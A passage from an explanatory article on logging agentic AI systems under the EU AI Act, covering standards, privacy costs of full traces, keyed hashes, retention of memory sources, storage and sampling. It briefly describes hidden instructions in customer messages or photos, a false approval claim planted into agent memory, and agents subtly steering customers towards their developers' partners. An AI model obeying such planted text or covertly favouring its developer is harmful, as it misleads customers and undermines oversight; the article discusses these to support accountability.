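A broader reading of Article 12 would help much more. Arguably, losing a payment limit in compaction is an event relevant to identifying a risk, so a compliant system should be able to record it. A log with that event, the retrieved passages and the customer's messages would narrow the four explanations to two, as the full record did.

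Technical standards may settle some of this. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI systems' logging capabilities and a common way of organising the logged information. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 was in final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still at an earlier stage. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging*, refers to a 2026 edition of the international standard but still labels the German version a final draft. This is not enough evidence to treat the international standard as published.

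According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft covers using risk management to identify which events to log, as well as the events that deployers need for monitoring. This could make Article 12 more specific. But if each company identifies its own events, a company that hasn't considered compaction a risk may still not log it.

Chan and colleagues' proposal, which comes from outside the EU institutions, is more specific to agents than these general rules. For example, it includes agent identifiers, which Article 12 does not explicitly require. But the proposal has no legal force.

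### What a full trace reveals about people

A record detailed enough to explain the refund also contains a lot about the customer. It could include their address, purchases, a photo of the lamp that shows the inside of their home, and anything they pasted into the chat by mistake. Tool results can contain passwords and access keys.

The trace records employees too. If it includes every approval request, the retailer can calculate how often each manager says no and how long they take to decide. These figures could show that a manager is too tired to review properly, but a company could also use them to rank staff by speed. Article 26 will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

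Collecting these records in one place creates a new target. The order database, the payment system and the help desk may each have their own access controls, but a trace store can contain copies of data from all three, so an intruder would need to break into only the trace store.

Privacy measures reduce these risks, but most of them also take something away from a later investigation:

| Measure | Example | What a reviewer loses |
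|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | Don't save customers' messages | The ability to rule out a hidden instruction |
| Redaction | Replace names and card numbers | Links between sessions, and any attack hidden in a removed field |
| Keyed hashes | Save a code in place of an order number | The original value, unless another system still has it |
| Separate encrypted store | Keep full text apart from the trace | Nothing at first, but all the text if someone loses the key |
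| Access rules | Hide customers' photos from finance staff | Evidence that a particular reviewer may need |
| Retention limits | Delete full text after six months | The ability to reread or rerun older decisions |

Minimisation is the most reliable protection because nobody can steal text that the retailer never saved. It is also the hardest to reverse, since a retailer that saves only the fields needed for the questions it expects cannot answer questions it did not anticipate.

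Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers. An ordinary hash would protect an order number poorly. If order numbers have seven digits, there are only 10 million of them, and an intruder could hash them all and look for matches. A keyed hash,

tag = HMAC(*k*, *x*)

combines the value *x* with a secret key *k*, so this attack fails without the key. The same order number always produces the same tag under one key, which lets a reviewer connect two events without seeing the number. As with ordinary hashes, any change to a text breaks the match, so a reviewer could confirm that the agent received a known version of the help page, but couldn't search the tags for pages that say something similar.

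Shah and Kathrotia propose an encrypted or access-controlled store for text that a reviewer will need to read, such as tool arguments, transcripts and constraints dropped in compaction. The main record would keep a hash of the text and a pointer to it.

This arrangement also eases a conflict between deletion and tamper-evident logs. Under the GDPR, customers can in some circumstances have their data erased, but removing a message from a hash chain would break the chain. If the chain contains only a keyed hash of the message, the retailer can delete the message and the chain still verifies. The reviewer can still tell that a message existed and when it arrived, but can no longer read it.

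Access rules work best when they are based on what each person needs to find out. A finance reviewer usually needs the amount, the retrieved policy and the approval, whereas a security investigator needs the customer's full message and photo. A reviewer who can't see the photo should still see that the record has one. Otherwise they might find no hidden instruction in the text and rule one out, when it could be in the photo. The retailer should also log who opens the full text, since an employee can misuse it without changing anything.

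### How long to keep the full text

datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for companies' deletion schedules. It suits a refund that someone questions after a week. It works less well for an agent with persistent memory.

Suppose that on January 5 a customer says, "A manager told me I don't need approval," and the memory system saves this as a fact. The retailer deletes the conversation in July. In October the agent reads the memory and pays a refund. The October trace is complete, but the retailer no longer has evidence that the claim came from the customer.

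To prevent this, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the parts of a conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists, which could mean keeping personal data for years. The retailer could instead let memories expire with their sources, but the agent would then forget customers' preferences every six months. Expiry is clearly better for a claim about approvals, but the retailer could probably keep a memory that a customer prefers email and accept a weaker record of where it came from.

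### Who gains power from the records

A single company that held every part of the record could explain the refund fastest, but it would also learn a lot about other companies. A large model provider, for example, might see the prompts, documents and customer complaints of thousands of businesses, some of which compete with it.

Chan and colleagues are concerned that their visibility measures could concentrate power and harm privacy. They expect companies that provide access to agents to hold substantial power if people come to rely on agents for essential tasks. They also warn that agents could subtly favour their developers, as large digital platforms favour their own products. If a shopping agent steered customers towards its developer's partners, the best evidence might be in logs that only the developer controlled.

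If each company keeps its own records, no central store is needed, but investigations are slower. The companies could save shared request numbers, deposit hashes of their logs with an outside party, and disclose the underlying text only for a specific dispute. An investigator could then reconstruct one refund without seeing the records of the retailer's other customers. This would still require every company to keep its records long enough, which is uncertain because of the gaps in Articles 19 and 26(6).

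### Storage and delay

The basic records are small. Suppose each transfer record takes 524 bytes, which is enough for a dozen 32-byte hashes and some identifiers, labels and times. Then

1,000 transfers × 524 bytes ≈ 0.52 megabytes

and a company with a million such runs a day would add about 0.52 terabytes daily. Six months of records would come to about 96 terabytes. At an assumed storage price of $20 per terabyte a month, that is roughly $1,900 a month, which is very little for a company running a million agents a day.

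Full text can take far more space, depending on how the harness saves it. The coding-agent runs described earlier averaged about 104,000 tokens and 230 turns. If half of those turns were model calls, the context grew steadily, and each token took four bytes, saving the whole context again for every call would take about 24 megabytes per run. Saving each piece once and referring to it by its hash would take about 0.4 megabytes, and a reviewer could still reconstruct every context exactly.

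Screenshots are harder to compress. An agent that operates a website through images might save a new half-megabyte screenshot at each step, almost a thousand times the size of a basic record. At 1,000 steps per run, a million daily runs would produce about 500 terabytes a day.

Writing the basic records barely slows an agent down. Shah and Kathrotia report that their records and checks add only microseconds when no model is needed. At 100 microseconds each, recording and checking 1,000 transfers would add a tenth of a second. Recording and sealing the same transfers with Rhodes and Kang's prototype would take about 0.8 seconds. These delays are separate from the time that software or a manager takes to check an action before it happens.

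Checks that need a model, such as whether a summary has kept every constraint, are much slower and cost more than those that don't. The harness can limit the expense by running the summary check only when it compacts the context. An attacker can also raise costs by flooding the harness with events, which Shah and Kathrotia list as an unsolved problem. This could overflow the log buffer and lose records that an investigator needs.

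Reading the records may cost more than keeping them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used around $300 of computing credits per transcript. Few retailers would spend that much to investigate an $80 refund. Labels and links that let a reviewer find the right step without reading the whole run could save more money than cheaper storage.

### Why sampling misses rare events

To save money, a company can keep only a random share of its traces. This works well for questions about common behaviour, such as how long a typical refund takes. It works badly for a rare mistake. If the company keeps a fraction *q* of its runs and a problem occurs in *k* of them, the chance of keeping at least one example is

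1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If a company keeps traces of 1 percent of runs and three runs issue improper refunds, the chance that it has kept at least one of those three traces is about 3 percent. The problem would have to occur 69 times for that chance to reach 50 percent. If a customer disputes a particular decision, the chance that the company has the trace of that decision is 1 percent, however many other traces it keeps.

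A better method is to decide whether to keep each run after it has finished, and to keep every run with an error, a blocked action or a complaint. The $80 refund had no blocked action or complaint at first. A rule about errors might catch it because the first payment attempt timed out, but an identical refund without a timeout would look like a success. A rule that keeps every run involving money would catch both, but it would still miss the uneventful conversation in January that put a false approval into memory.

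Sampling also makes it harder to join records from different companies. If the retailer and the payment company each independently keep a random 10 percent of their traces, both will have kept their traces for only 1 percent of refunds. The retailer can avoid this by sending its decision on whether to keep a trace along with the request, if the payment company follows that decision.

The basic records cost little, so it seems reasonable to keep them for every run and keep the full text for only a sample. If the retailer had discarded the text for a refund, a reviewer could still match the hash of the retrieved passage to an archived copy of the outdated help page, but could not check the customer's message for a hidden instruction.
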